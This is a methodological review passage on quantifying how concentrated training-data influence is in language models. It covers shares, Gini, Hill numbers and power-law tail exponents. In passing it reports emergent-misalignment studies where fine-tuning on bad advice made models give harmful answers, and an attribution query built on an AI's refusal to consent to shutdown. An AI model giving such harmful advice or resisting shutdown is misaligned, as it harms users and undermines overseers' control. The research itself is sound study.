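For the larger model, the share held by the top documents rose faster for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues were surprised, because they had thought that facts would be more likely to depend on a few documents. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorising it, so relevant documents also appear further down the ranking. This fits their finding that the answer to a factual question often appeared several times among the top 500 documents.

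They also consider whether noise explains the difference between the two kinds of question. For the reasoning query whose scores fell most steeply with rank, the top document was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse, although the question was about the slope of a line. But noise should affect both kinds, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

In absolute terms, however, the top documents had more total influence for most factual questions than for reasoning questions. A reasoning question could therefore have a larger top-5-percent share even though each of its top documents had less effect on the answer. Shares don't measure the size of the scores, so a study of how much a model depends on individual documents needs to report that as well.

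Both studies include a caveat about dividing by the sum of the positive scores, because negative influence may cancel much of it. Their scores also cover only part of the pretraining data, which can bias the shares.

*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) measured concentration across individual tokens in a study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. The data were 6,849 medical questions answered with bad advice, containing 409,330 response tokens. Each token's score was how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. For a Llama model, the top 1 percent of tokens held 9.6 percent of the total positive score, the top 5 percent held 32.4 percent and the top 10 percent held 50.5 percent. The Gini coefficient was 0.71.

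These scores measure what the model learned to predict, not the effect of leaving a token out of training. To test that effect, Masud and Parvez fine-tuned a smaller model on the same text but did not train it to predict the 40 percent of tokens with the highest scores. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 8.6 to 0.4 percent, compared with 8.0 percent when a random 40 percent were left out. The ranking clearly identified tokens that mattered. But the published points imply that the top 40 percent held at least 67 percent of the positive mass, so the test doesn't show whether leaving out a much smaller group would have been enough.

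The table below compares these results with three theoretical distributions. The positive scores would follow the half-normal distribution if all the scores were normally distributed noise around zero.

| Distribution or study | Unit | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | – | 3.6% | 15% | 26% | 0.41 |
| Exponential | – | 5.6% | 20% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | – | 22% | 37% | 46% | 0.50 |
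| Grosse and colleagues, 22B model | Sequence | 12–52% | – | – | – |
| Ruis and colleagues | Document | – | about 20% | – | – |
| Masud and Parvez, Llama | Token | 9.6% | 32.4% | 50.5% | 0.71 |
| Masud and Parvez, Qwen | Token | – | 31.2% | – | 0.73 |

The published top-5-percent share of 20 percent is not especially high, since noise alone would produce 15 percent and an exponential distribution would produce almost exactly 20. The scores at the very top of these rankings approximately followed a power law, but the top 5 percent contains so many documents that its share is a poor measure of concentration among the first few hundred. Grosse and colleagues found top-1-percent shares at least three times what noise would produce, which is stronger evidence of concentration.

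The token scores have a higher Gini than the Pareto distribution, but their top 1 percent holds less than half as large a share of the total. Most of their Gini comes from differences further down the list. If the lower 90 percent of tokens all had equal scores, the published points for Llama would give a Gini of only about 0.41. Crossing curves also occur in practice. The Qwen list has a lower top-5-percent share than the Llama list but a higher Gini, which is only possible if their curves cross.

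### What the top documents are

Some studies describe which documents rank highest without measuring how much influence they have. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 236 texts, half of them passages from the volunteers' edits and half random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They then used MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, to estimate each text's influence on 80 questions about animal welfare.

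They repeated this with five different random training orders. Each time, the ten most influential texts were all the volunteers' edits. If the ranking were random, the chance of this in a single run would be about 1 in 1,250. For 90 general questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten were edits, about as many as chance would produce.

This is good evidence that the edits mattered more than unrelated text for questions about animal welfare, but not that the influence was concentrated. The top ten texts could all be edits and hold almost all of the influence, or little more than 4 percent of it if all 236 texts had nearly equal scores with the edits slightly ahead. Brazilek and colleagues report that the average scores of the two groups differed by 0.0028 to 0.0039, depending on the training order, but a share can't be calculated from a difference between averages.

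The control texts had nothing to do with animal welfare, so similar material by writers other than the volunteers might have ranked just as high. The texts in the top ten also varied somewhat between training orders. A passage about a restaurant chain's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens made the top ten in four of the five runs, and several other passages did in three.

If a study reports both the composition of the top group and its share of the mass, readers can calculate how much of the total mass a category's top tokens hold. Masud and Parvez looked for words that express more certainty than the advice deserves, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". In the Llama results, this category made up 5.3 percent of all tokens but held 12.9 percent of the mass within the top 1 percent. The top 1 percent held 9.6 percent of the total mass, so the category's words in that group held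 only about 1.2 percent of the total, even though the category was overrepresented there.

Even a large top-k share does not show that a behaviour depends on the top documents. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this dependence by retraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45 percent of its answers to a set of test questions misaligned. Removing the most influential 20 percent of the examples reduced this to about 40 percent. Removing the least influential 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent, and removing a random 20 percent hardly changed it.

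Yet training on a random 5 percent of the data, about 300 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all of it. A few hundred examples could therefore produce the behaviour without any particular few hundred being necessary. If the examples' effects added up, removing a random fifth of them would have reduced the misalignment rate from 45 to about 36 percent.

Paulo and colleagues also checked whether the ranking was informative between its two ends. Their removal results could have come from a few strongly harmful examples, a few that counteracted them and a large middle group that were all alike. They divided the ranking into tenths and trained a separate model on each. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. In between,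 the rate declined fairly steadily, though not at every step. The examples differed in importance along the whole ranking, with no sharp boundary between a few important ones and the rest.

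## The effective number of contributing documents

A top-1-percent share or a Gini coefficient does not directly give a number of documents, but the effective number does.

### Averaging the shares

The only requirement for an effective number is that it equals N when N documents share the influence equally and the rest have none. One way to meet this requirement, which van Dam (2019) explains in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, is to take the reciprocal of the average share. With N equally influential documents, each has a share of 1/N, so the average is 1/N and its reciprocal is N.

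The average is weighted by influence. If we draw one of the 100 units of influence in the made-up corpus at random, there is a 40 percent chance that its document's share is 0.40, a 20 percent chance that it is 0.20, and so on. The average is therefore 0.40² + 0.20² + … + 0.02² = 0.2258, and its reciprocal is 4.43. By this measure, influence is as concentrated across the ten documents as it would be across 4.43 equal ones.

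Other kinds of average also meet the requirement, because any average of N identical values is that value. The geometric mean of the shares, weighted in the same way, is 0.160, which gives an effective number of 6.23. A parameter q, called the order, selects the kind of average. If pᵢ is document i's share, the effective number of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where the sum covers documents with non-zero shares. These are the Hill numbers, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973 to measure the diversity of species. The formula breaks down at q = 1 and q = ∞, but it approaches a definite value in both cases.

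| Order q | Average used | Effective number | Ten made-up scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmonic mean | Number of documents with non-zero scores | 10 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of Shannon entropy | 6.23 |
| 2 | Arithmetic mean | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 4.43 |
| ∞ | Largest share | 1/(largest share) | 2.5 |

The effective number of order 1 uses Shannon entropy, which here measures uncertainty about which document a randomly drawn unit of influence belongs to.

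Multiplying the number of documents by 1 minus the Gini coefficient also meets the requirement, and gives 4.84 for the made-up scores. But Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, proves that only the Hill numbers meet both this requirement and a short list of further conditions. One of these is modularity, which means that if the documents belong to separate websites, the effective number for the whole corpus depends only on each site's share of the influence and its own effective number. The Gini-based count is not modular because it depends on each document's rank in the corpus, which depends on the scores at every other site.

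Effective numbers also respond differently from the Gini coefficient when documents are added. Adding ten documents with scores of zero to the made-up corpus leaves every Hill number unchanged but raises the Gini from 0.516 to 0.758. Adding instead ten unrelated documents with the same scores as the original ten doubles every Hill number but leaves the Gini at 0.516.

Merging two documents lowers any Hill number of order above zero, unless one of them has no influence, in which case the number stays the same. Grouping the documents by website reduces the order-2 number from 4.43 to 3.73 when each of five sites pairs a high score with a low one, and to 1.98 when the top three documents share a site. The Gini coefficient falls in the first case and rises in the second.

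Dividing an effective number by the number of documents measures how evenly the documents share the influence, regardless of how many there are. For the made-up scores, the order-2 ratio is 0.443. Inoua's alternative to the Gini is 1 minus this ratio, or 0.557, so the two measures contain the same information.

### Choosing the order

A higher order q gives more weight to the largest shares, so the effective number falls as q rises, unless all the non-zero shares are equal, in which case it stays the same. Leinster gives the example of the great apes. There are eight species, but humans make up 99.99 percent of the individuals. The effective number of species is 8 at order 0 and about 1.0002 at order 2.

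Order 0 is rarely useful for influence scores. Few scores are exactly zero, so it is close to the number of documents scored. *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) describes the same problem in signal processing and replaces the count of non-zero values with higher-order effective numbers, which hardly change when the values change slightly. Order ∞, in contrast, depends entirely on the top document, so one mistaken score can determine it.

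Orders 1 and 2 use the whole list but can still differ greatly. Suppose ten documents share half of the influence equally, and a million others share the other half equally. The effective numbers are:

- 1,000,010 at order 0
- about 6,325 at order 1
- 40 at order 2
- 20 at order ∞.

None of these is 10, even though ten documents account for half of the influence. The order-2 number is 40 because those ten documents contribute 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, which is nearly all of the sum of squared shares. An effective number describes how concentrated the list is and doesn't identify a group of documents to delete. Deleting the 40 highest-scoring documents here would remove just over half of the influence.

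Leinster warns that, with so many measures available, a researcher might choose, consciously or not, the one that best supports a desired conclusion. The remedy is to plot D_q against q, which gives a curve that ecologists call a diversity profile. All the shares can be recovered from the profile, though not which document has which share.

Profiles can cross, as Lorenz curves can. The second made-up corpus, in which five documents have scores of 20 and five have scores of zero, has an effective number of 5 at every positive order. The original corpus is more diffuse at order 1, where its effective number is 6.23, but more concentrated at order 2, where it is 4.43. Crossings are common in real data. Leinster used published counts of marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf and found that the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites.

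If a study reports the effective number at only one order, readers can sometimes bound it at another. The order-∞ number lies between the square root of the order-2 number and the order-2 number. An order-2 number of 4.43 therefore means the largest share is between about 23 and 48 percent. In the made-up corpus, it is 40 percent.

Order 1 has an advantage for studies with several queries, because the effective number for the combined list is the typical number for a single query multiplied by an effective number of distinct queries. Van Dam describes this relationship for species in forest plots. In the earlier example of 100 queries that each depend on a different document, the number is 1 for each query and 100 for the combined list, so there are 100 distinct queries. If a second query gives the ten made-up documents the same scores in reverse order, the number is 6.23 for each query and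 8.61 for the combined list. The two queries then count as only 1.38 distinct queries, because they depend on the same ten documents in different proportions.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of the news topics people read about, also calculates the order-1 effective number for individual readers and for whole groups. It reports this number alongside a normalised Gini coefficient and the share of reading on the ten most popular topics.

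### The same formula under other names

Several fields use the order-2 number. Ecologists call it the inverse Simpson concentration. It is the average number of random pairs of animals they would need to draw from a community to get two of the same species. Political scientists use Hill numbers to measure the effective number of parties in a parliament.

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. Its reciprocal is the order-2 effective number. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates this number for networks of organisations that supply the AI industry. For AI models, the index is 0.036, equivalent to about 27.6 organisations with equal shares. The network for AI data includes 559 organisations, but its effective number is only 38.2.

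In physics, the formula measures whether a wave spreads through a material or stays trapped in one place. Weigmann, Schaefer and Drossel (2026), in *Localization in tight-binding models with power-law distributed couplings*, calculate the participation ratio of waves on a grid of N sites. If ψᵢ is the wave's amplitude at site i, the ratio is

(Σ ψᵢ²)² / Σ ψᵢ⁴

The participation ratio is 1 if the whole wave is at one site and N if the amplitude is the same at all N sites. It is also an order-2 effective number, but with shares proportional to the squared amplitudes. A simple sine wave along a line of sites has a participation ratio of 2N/3. If the shares were proportional to the absolute amplitudes instead, the effective number for the same wave would be about 0.81N.

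Applying the physicists' formula directly to the ten made-up scores gives 1.86 instead of 4.43, because the formula squares the scores, which raises the first document's share from 40 to 71 percent. Squaring never makes a list look more diffuse. Two studies could report very different effective numbers for identical scores if only one of them squares them first.

Quantum physicists square the amplitude at a site because the result is proportional to the probability of finding the particle there. There is no similar reason to square influence scores. The linear approximation adds the scores themselves, so a document with a score of 40 has twice the estimated effect of one with a score of 20, whereas squaring would give it four times the weight. Squaring removes minus signs, but that alone does not make squared scores a sensible measure of influence.

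The term "inverse participation ratio" also has conflicting definitions. *Anisotropic Topological Anderson Transitions in Chiral Symmetry Classes* (2022) defines it as the sum of the fourth powers of normalised amplitudes, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the wave is at a single site. *kdotpy* (2024), which documents semiconductor simulation software, uses the term for the reciprocal of that sum, which grows as the wave spreads out. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. For influence scores, it makes sense to define the inverse participation ratio as the sum of squared shares and the order-2 number as its reciprocal. The sum is 0.2258 for the made-up corpus.

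### Norm ratios

In signal processing and machine learning, the same quantity often appears as a ratio of norms. The L1 norm of a list is the sum of its absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squares. For non-negative scores,

(L1/L2)² = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ² = 1/Σ pᵢ²

which is the order-2 number. For the made-up scores, L1 is 100 and L2 is 47.5, so the result is again 4.43. As *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) points out, a list with k large values and many small ones has a squared ratio of about k. This works best when the large values are similar in size and the small ones add up to little.

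*Minimization of the q-ratio sparsity with 1&lt;q≤∞ for signal recovery* (2020) extends the relationship to other orders q with the formula (L1/Lq)^(q/(q−1)). Its example is a list of 50 values in which the i-th is proportional to 1/i². All 50 are non-zero, but the effective number is 2.44 at order 2 and 1.63 at order ∞.

Grosse and colleagues filtered out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens. Their method divides a sequence's influence among its tokens, and they marked the sequence as spurious if the L2 norm of its token scores divided by the L1 norm exceeded 2/3. This is equivalent to an effective number below (3/2)² = 2.25 tokens. A sequence whose influence came equally from two tokens would have a ratio of 0.71 and be filtered out, while one whose influence came equally from three would have a ratio of 0.58 and pass.

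The rule also guarantees that at least one of the 512 tokens in every marked sequence holds more than 44 percent of the sequence's absolute influence. The sum of squared shares can't exceed the largest share, and in a marked sequence that sum is above (2/3)² ≈ 0.44.

### Counting near-duplicates as less than separate documents

Hill numbers treat all documents as completely different, so 100 equally influential copies of one text count as 100 documents at every order. Grouping copies avoids this, but when texts overlap only partly, a researcher has to decide which ones to group together.

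Leinster and the mathematical biologist Christina Cobbold developed a version of the Hill numbers that avoids this decision. It uses a similarity between each pair of documents, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. If zᵢⱼ is the similarity between documents i and j, the order-2 version is

1 / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The sum is the average similarity between two documents drawn at random in proportion to their influence. If no two different documents are similar, only the squared shares remain in the sum, and the result is the ordinary order-2 effective number.

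Two equally influential documents with similarity z count as 2/(1 + z) documents, so they count as 1.33 documents if z is 0.5. If the first two documents in the made-up corpus had a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair had a similarity of 0, the effective number would fall from 4.43 to 2.70. The 100 copies would count as one document, or as 1.05 if each pair had a similarity of 0.95.

Accounting for similarity can reverse a comparison of diversity. In Leinster's example, butterfly counts from a rainforest in Ecuador give an order-2 number of species of 3.68 for the canopy and 3.21 for the understorey. But most of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of the same genus. With a similarity of 0.5 between species in the same genus, the numbers become 2.43 and 2.84, so the understorey comes out as more diverse.

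The similarity assigned to unrelated documents limits the effective number. If every pair has a similarity of at least 0.1, the effective number can't exceed 10, even for a corpus of 5 million documents. A measure that gives unrelated English texts a score of 0.1 just because they share common words would therefore make all influence look concentrated. Leinster argues that ignoring similarity amounts to assuming that different items have nothing in common, which overestimates diversity.

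Vendi scores use similarity in another way. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) defines them using a matrix of the similarities between N items, divided by N. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to 1, and the Vendi score of order q is their Hill number of order q. If the collection consists of exact copies of several completely different items, each distinct item has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its share of the collection.

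Pasarkar and Dieng's Vendi scores give every item equal weight, so they measure the variety of a set of documents without regard to influence. Multiplying each similarity by √(pᵢpⱼ) instead of dividing it by N would weight the documents by their influence shares. The eigenvalues would still add up to 1, and a set of completely different documents would again have its ordinary Hill numbers. At order 2, this is the same as squaring the similarities in Leinster and Cobbold's formula, so partial overlap lowers the count less. The made-up corpus with a similarity of 0.9 between its first two documents would have an effective number of 2.81 instead of 2.70.

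The computation needed to find all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of items, so an exact calculation is infeasible for millions of documents. Pasarkar and Dieng suggest using a smaller sample. Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 number is easier to estimate for a large corpus, because a researcher can draw pairs of documents in proportion to their influence, average the similarity within each pair, and take the reciprocal of that average.

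Van Dam objects that pairwise similarities miss some differences between collections. Suppose three documents each contain three facts, and each pair has one fact in common. The documents contain seven different facts if all three pairs share the same fact, but only six if each pair shares a different one. The pairwise similarities are identical in both cases, so any measure based on them gives the same result. Van Dam's measure compares the contents of the whole collection and gives 2.08 documents in the first case and 1.89 in the second.

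None of these methods corrects the influence scores themselves, which can still overstate the combined effect of near-duplicates.

### Effective numbers in attribution research

No study of training-data attribution for language models appears to have reported an effective number of documents of order 1 or above. Dagli and colleagues published counts of non-zero scores, which are effective numbers of order 0, but these counts do not measure how evenly influence is spread across the documents.

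*Business Entity Entropy* (2025) defines each document's share as the fraction of the known facts about a company that the document contains, and calculates the entropy of these shares. The exponential of that entropy would be an effective number of documents, but it would measure how the facts are spread across documents rather than how much each document influenced a model.

The nearest equivalent for training examples is in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023), a theoretical analysis of models that generate images by gradually removing noise. If such a model fits its training set perfectly, each step depends on a weighted average of the training examples. The paper estimates the number of examples with non-negligible weight as 1/Y, where Y is the sum of the squared weights.

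In a simplified case with a very large dataset, Y is close to zero when there is a lot of noise, so the weight is spread over a huge number of examples. As the noise falls, a quantity β rises, and once it passes a critical value β_c, Y averages 1 − β_c/β. When β is twice β_c, Y averages one half, which corresponds to about two examples. These weights come from the formula for an ideal model, so they do not measure what would happen if someone added or removed an example.

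The published top-k shares for language models are compatible with a wide range of effective numbers. For the most concentrated query in Grosse and colleagues' study, the top 1 percent of positively scored sequences held 52 percent of the positive influence. If there were 5 million such sequences, the order-2 number could be anywhere from about 4, if a single sequence held almost all of the top group's influence, to about 183,000, if all 50,000 sequences in that group had equal scores. For the least concentrated query, where the top 1 percent held 12 percent, the range would be from about 81 to 2.25 million.

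A high effective number is also weak evidence that many documents contributed. If all the scores were normally distributed noise around zero, the order-2 number would be about 64 percent of the number of documents with positive scores. Five million positive scores would then give an effective number of about 3.2 million, even though no document had any influence. The effective number also tends to grow with the number of documents scored, so it means little unless a study reports both.

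Attribution studies could report these numbers with almost no extra computation. The order-1, order-2 and order-∞ numbers all require the sum of the scores. Order 1 also requires the sum of each score multiplied by its logarithm, order 2 the sum of the squared scores, and order ∞ the highest score. A program can update all of these as it scores each document.

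## Estimating a power-law exponent for the largest scores

A power-law exponent describes only the top of the ranking. Scores have a power-law tail if, above some cutoff x_min, the fraction of the remaining scores that exceed x is

P(score > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α)

Doubling x divides the number of documents that score above it by 2^α, where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, half as many documents score above 0.02 nats as above 0.01 nats. If α is 3, an eighth as many do. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Multiplying every score by the same number does not change α, so the unit doesn't matter.

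The exponent also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean and variance. The average of x^m is finite only if α is greater than m (Santos and Cajueiro, 2024, *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*), so the mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. Any actual list of scores has a finite variance, but if α is below 2, the variance tends to keep growing as a researcher scores more documents, because larger samples contain scores far above the earlier ones.

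### Calculating the exponent

To estimate α, a researcher sorts the scores, chooses a cutoff and keeps the k scores above it. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the value of α that makes these scores most probable, is

α = k / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

This is the Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill published in 1975. It works because the logarithms of xᵢ/x_min follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. The average of the k logarithms therefore estimates 1/α, and its reciprocal estimates α. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the average has a relative standard error of 1/√k, and the estimate of α has a standard error of about α/√k.

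Suppose the cutoff for the ten made-up scores is 5. The five scores above it are 40, 20, 10, 8 and 6, which are 8, 4, 2, 1.6 and 1.2 times the cutoff. The logarithms of these ratios add up to 4.81, so α is 5/4.81 = 1.04, with a standard error of 1.04/√5 = 0.46. Two standard errors on either side give a range from about 0.1 to 2.0, so five scores are too few to tell whether the tail is extremely heavy or only moderately so. With 500 scores above the cutoff and the same α, the standard error would be 0.05.

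In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2007), a standard guide to fitting power laws, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman count every score at or above the cutoff. A score equal to the cutoff adds 1 to k but nothing to the sum of logarithms, so counting it in the example would raise the estimate from 1.04 to 1.25. Santos and Cajueiro leave it out because this makes the estimate of 1/α unbiased. For a tail of 500 scores, the choice changes the result by only 0.2 percent.

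### Choosing the cutoff

Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the fit uses only scores above a cutoff. A cutoff that is too low biases α by including scores that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high increases the standard error by discarding useful scores.

Setting the cutoff too low is usually worse than setting it too high. Clauset and colleagues generated 5,000 samples of 2,500 values each from a distribution that follows a power law above 100 and an exponential curve below it. The average estimate of the exponent was accurate with a cutoff of 100. It moved away from the true value rapidly as they lowered the cutoff, but only slowly as they raised it.

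One way to choose a cutoff is to plot α against k (a Hill plot) and pick a value of k from a range where α is roughly constant. Clauset and colleagues object that this method is subjective and sensitive to noise among the highest scores.

They recommend choosing the cutoff that brings the data closest to the fitted power law. They measure closeness by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fraction of tail scores above any value and the fraction that the power law predicts. With a cutoff of 5 in the made-up corpus, four of the five tail scores, or 80 percent, are 8 or higher. The fitted power law predicts 61 percent, and the gap of 0.19 is the largest for this cutoff. Repeating the calculation for other cutoffs gives:

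| Scores above the cutoff (k) | Cutoff | α | Standard error | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.09 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.04 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The two methods agree here. The estimate of α stays close to 1 for k from 2 to 6 and then falls, and the distance is smallest at a cutoff of 5. But the distance at a cutoff of 4 is almost as small, and a slightly different score could have made it the smaller of the two. Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 scores in the tail for the distance method to find the cutoff reliably in their simulations.

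The standard error α/√k leaves out the uncertainty from choosing a cutoff. Clauset and colleagues suggest including it by using a bootstrap. The researcher draws a new list of the same length at random from the original scores, allowing repeats, then chooses a cutoff and estimates α again. After about 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimates reflects the uncertainty from both choosing the cutoff and estimating α.

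A simpler approach, common in finance, is to keep a fixed number of the largest values, such as a tenth of the list or the square root of its length. For 5 million scores, these rules would keep 500,000 and about 2,200. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. both kept the top 500. A fixed number prevents a researcher from picking the cutoff that gives the most striking exponent, but it doesn't guarantee that the power law extends down to the 500th score. Reporting α for the top 250, 1,000 and 2,000 as well would show how much it depends on the cutoff.

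The Hill estimator is especially sensitive to a cutoff that is too low. An alternative is to fit a least-squares line to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the rank. Santos and Cajueiro show that the Hill estimator is nearly equivalent to fitting such a line with much more weight on the smaller scores. In a tail of 10,000 scores, the lowest 20 percent, which are the most likely to fall outside the true power-law range, receive about 90 percent of the weight.

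If the tail follows a power law exactly, the Hill estimator is more precise than the usual straight-line fit, which has twice the variance and so needs twice as many scores to achieve the same standard error. Santos and Cajueiro recommend calculating both, because a researcher can rarely tell an exact power law from an approximate one. A large difference between the two estimates would be a reason to try a higher cutoff.

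### Three exponents for the same tail

Researchers report power-law exponents in at least three ways. The tail exponent α is a survival exponent, meaning that the fraction of scores that exceed x is proportional to x^(−α). Other researchers report the exponent of the probability density, which describes how common scores near x are. The density exponent is α + 1, because the density is the rate at which this fraction falls as x increases, and differentiating x^(−α) gives a multiple of x^(−α−1).

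A third group reports the slope of a plot of log score against log rank. If the document at rank r has score x, then r documents score at least x, so r is proportional to x^(−α). Solving for x gives x proportional to r^(−1/α), so the slope is −1/α.

| Convention | Value in terms of α | Value if α = 2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival exponent | α | 2 | Santos and Cajueiro |
| Density exponent | α + 1 | 3 | Clauset and colleagues |
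| Slope of log score against log rank | −1/α | −0.5 | Ruis and colleagues |

The notation is inconsistent, because Clauset and colleagues use α for the density exponent and Ruis and colleagues use it for the rank slope. "Steeper" is also ambiguous. On a log-log plot of score against rank, a steeper line means a smaller tail exponent and more concentrated influence, but on a log-log plot of the fraction of scores above x, it means a larger exponent and less concentrated influence.

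Mistaking a density exponent for a survival exponent can completely change the result. In a pure Pareto distribution, where all the scores follow the power law and α is above 1, the top fraction p of documents holds

p^(1 − 1/α)

of the influence. If α is 1.1, the top 1 percent holds 66 percent of the influence. If α is 2.1, it holds only 9 percent, not much more than the 5.6 percent of an exponential distribution. A published exponent of 2.1 could mean either, depending on the convention.

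The gap is smaller but still large in short lists, which rarely contain the most extreme scores a heavy-tailed distribution can produce. In a typical list of 500 scores, the top five would hold about 30 percent of the influence if α were 1.1 and about 7 percent if α were 2.1.

The confusion also affects predictions about unscored documents. Grosse and colleagues fitted power laws partly to estimate how many sequences they would have to score to find enough highly influential ones. Finding the same number of documents with scores ten times as high requires scoring 10^α times as many documents, which is about 13 times as many if α is 1.1 and about 126 times if it is 2.1.

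### The exponents of Grosse and colleagues

For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues used maximum likelihood to estimate exponents for three queries: 2.1 for a plan to produce paperclips, 2.28 for an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, and 2.57 for a sentence completed with the composition of water. Their paper is inconsistent about which convention these numbers follow.

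The paper's power-law formula uses the survival convention, in which the fraction of scores above x falls as x^(−α). But the paper concludes that the standard deviation is infinite for all three queries by using the rule for density exponents, under which the nth moment is infinite if the exponent is below n + 1. All three exponents are above 2, so if they are survival exponents, the standard deviations are finite.

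The table below gives both readings, with standard errors for 500 scores. It also gives the implied ratio of the highest score to the 500th, about 500^(1/α), for each reading.

| Query | Reported exponent | α if survival exponent | Highest score ÷ 500th | α if density exponent | Highest score ÷ 500th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 2.1 | 2.1 ± 0.09 | 19 | 1.1 ± 0.05 | 280 |
| Shutdown | 2.28 | 2.28 ± 0.10 | 15 | 1.28 ± 0.06 | 130 |
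| Water | 2.57 | 2.57 ± 0.11 | 11 | 1.57 ± 0.07 | 52 |

The density reading seems more likely. Besides the rule about moments, Grosse and colleagues require the exponent to be greater than 1. A density exponent must be greater than 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1, whereas a survival exponent only has to be positive. Grosse and colleagues also test the fit by following Clauset and colleagues, who use density exponents throughout. In that convention, the fraction of scores above x falls as x^(−α+1), so leaving out the "+1" would give the formula that Grosse and colleagues printed.

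However, this does not prove that the numbers are density exponents. If the printed formula matches the one used in the fit, the mistake is in the statement about infinite standard deviations. A reader can't settle the question from the paper's wording, but could from the fitting code or the plotted tails. For the paperclip query, it would be enough to check whether the highest score is closer to 20 or to 280 times the 500th-highest, though the highest score varies a good deal by chance.

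The exponent differs by exactly 1 between the two readings, or about 9 to 20 standard errors, so the ambiguity matters far more than sampling error. For the paperclip query, a handful of sequences would account for much of the influence within the top 500 on the density reading, while that influence would be spread much more evenly on the survival reading. Neither reading gives the top 500's share of all the influence, because those sequences are only 0.01 percent of the ones scored and the power law may not hold for the rest.

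The three queries also had the heaviest tails. For the other queries, Grosse and colleagues report that the third or fourth moment was typically infinite. By their rule, the exponents for those queries would mostly be between 3 and 5, or α between 2 and 4 if they are density exponents.

### The slopes of Ruis and colleagues

Ruis and colleagues fitted a straight line to log score against log rank for each question's top 500 documents. They report average slopes separately for questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly. The values of α in brackets are the reciprocals of those averages, without the minus sign.

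| Model and answers | Reasoning questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct | −0.36 (α ≈ 2.8) | −0.34 (α ≈ 2.9) |
| 7B, incorrect | −0.33 (α ≈ 3.0) | −0.34 (α ≈ 2.9) |
| 35B, correct | −0.36 (α ≈ 2.8) | −0.32 (α ≈ 3.1) |
| 35B, incorrect | −0.38 (α ≈ 2.6) | −0.34 (α ≈ 2.9) |

All of these exponents are well above 2, so on the density reading the tails are much lighter than the three from Grosse and colleagues. With a slope of −0.36, the highest score would be about 9 times the 500th-highest.

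For correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, the average slopes for reasoning and factual questions differ by 0.02. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009) show in *Rank-1/2* that a slope fitted to n ranked values has a relative standard error of about √(2/n). For 500 documents this is 6.3 percent, or about 0.02 for a slope of −0.36. The difference between the averages is therefore no larger than the standard error for a single question, so a slope of −0.36 for one reasoning question and −0.34 for one factual question would be no evidence that their tails differ.

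Ordinary regression software understates the standard error of the slope because it treats the 500 points as independent, whereas each score in a sorted list depends on its neighbours. In simulations with 500 values and a true exponent of 1, Gabaix and Ibragimov found that the standard error given by the software averaged 0.004, while the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.063. Using the software's standard errors, a difference of 0.02 between two slopes could look highly significant. The straight-line fit also has a small bias, about 2 percent for 500 values, but this affects both kinds of question equally.

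Averages over many questions are more precise than single slopes, so a small difference between averages could still be real. Ruis and colleagues compared the slopes with a t-test. For the smaller model's correct answers, the difference had a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1. The difference had the opposite sign for incorrect answers, and they note that it disappeared when they compared all the questions.

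The t-test also assumes that the questions provide independent evidence. But all of them used the same 5 million documents, and for the smaller model, the scores for different questions about the slope of a line had an average correlation of 0.32. If a few unusual documents steepened the fitted line for one of these questions, they probably did the same for others, so the true p-value could be higher than reported.

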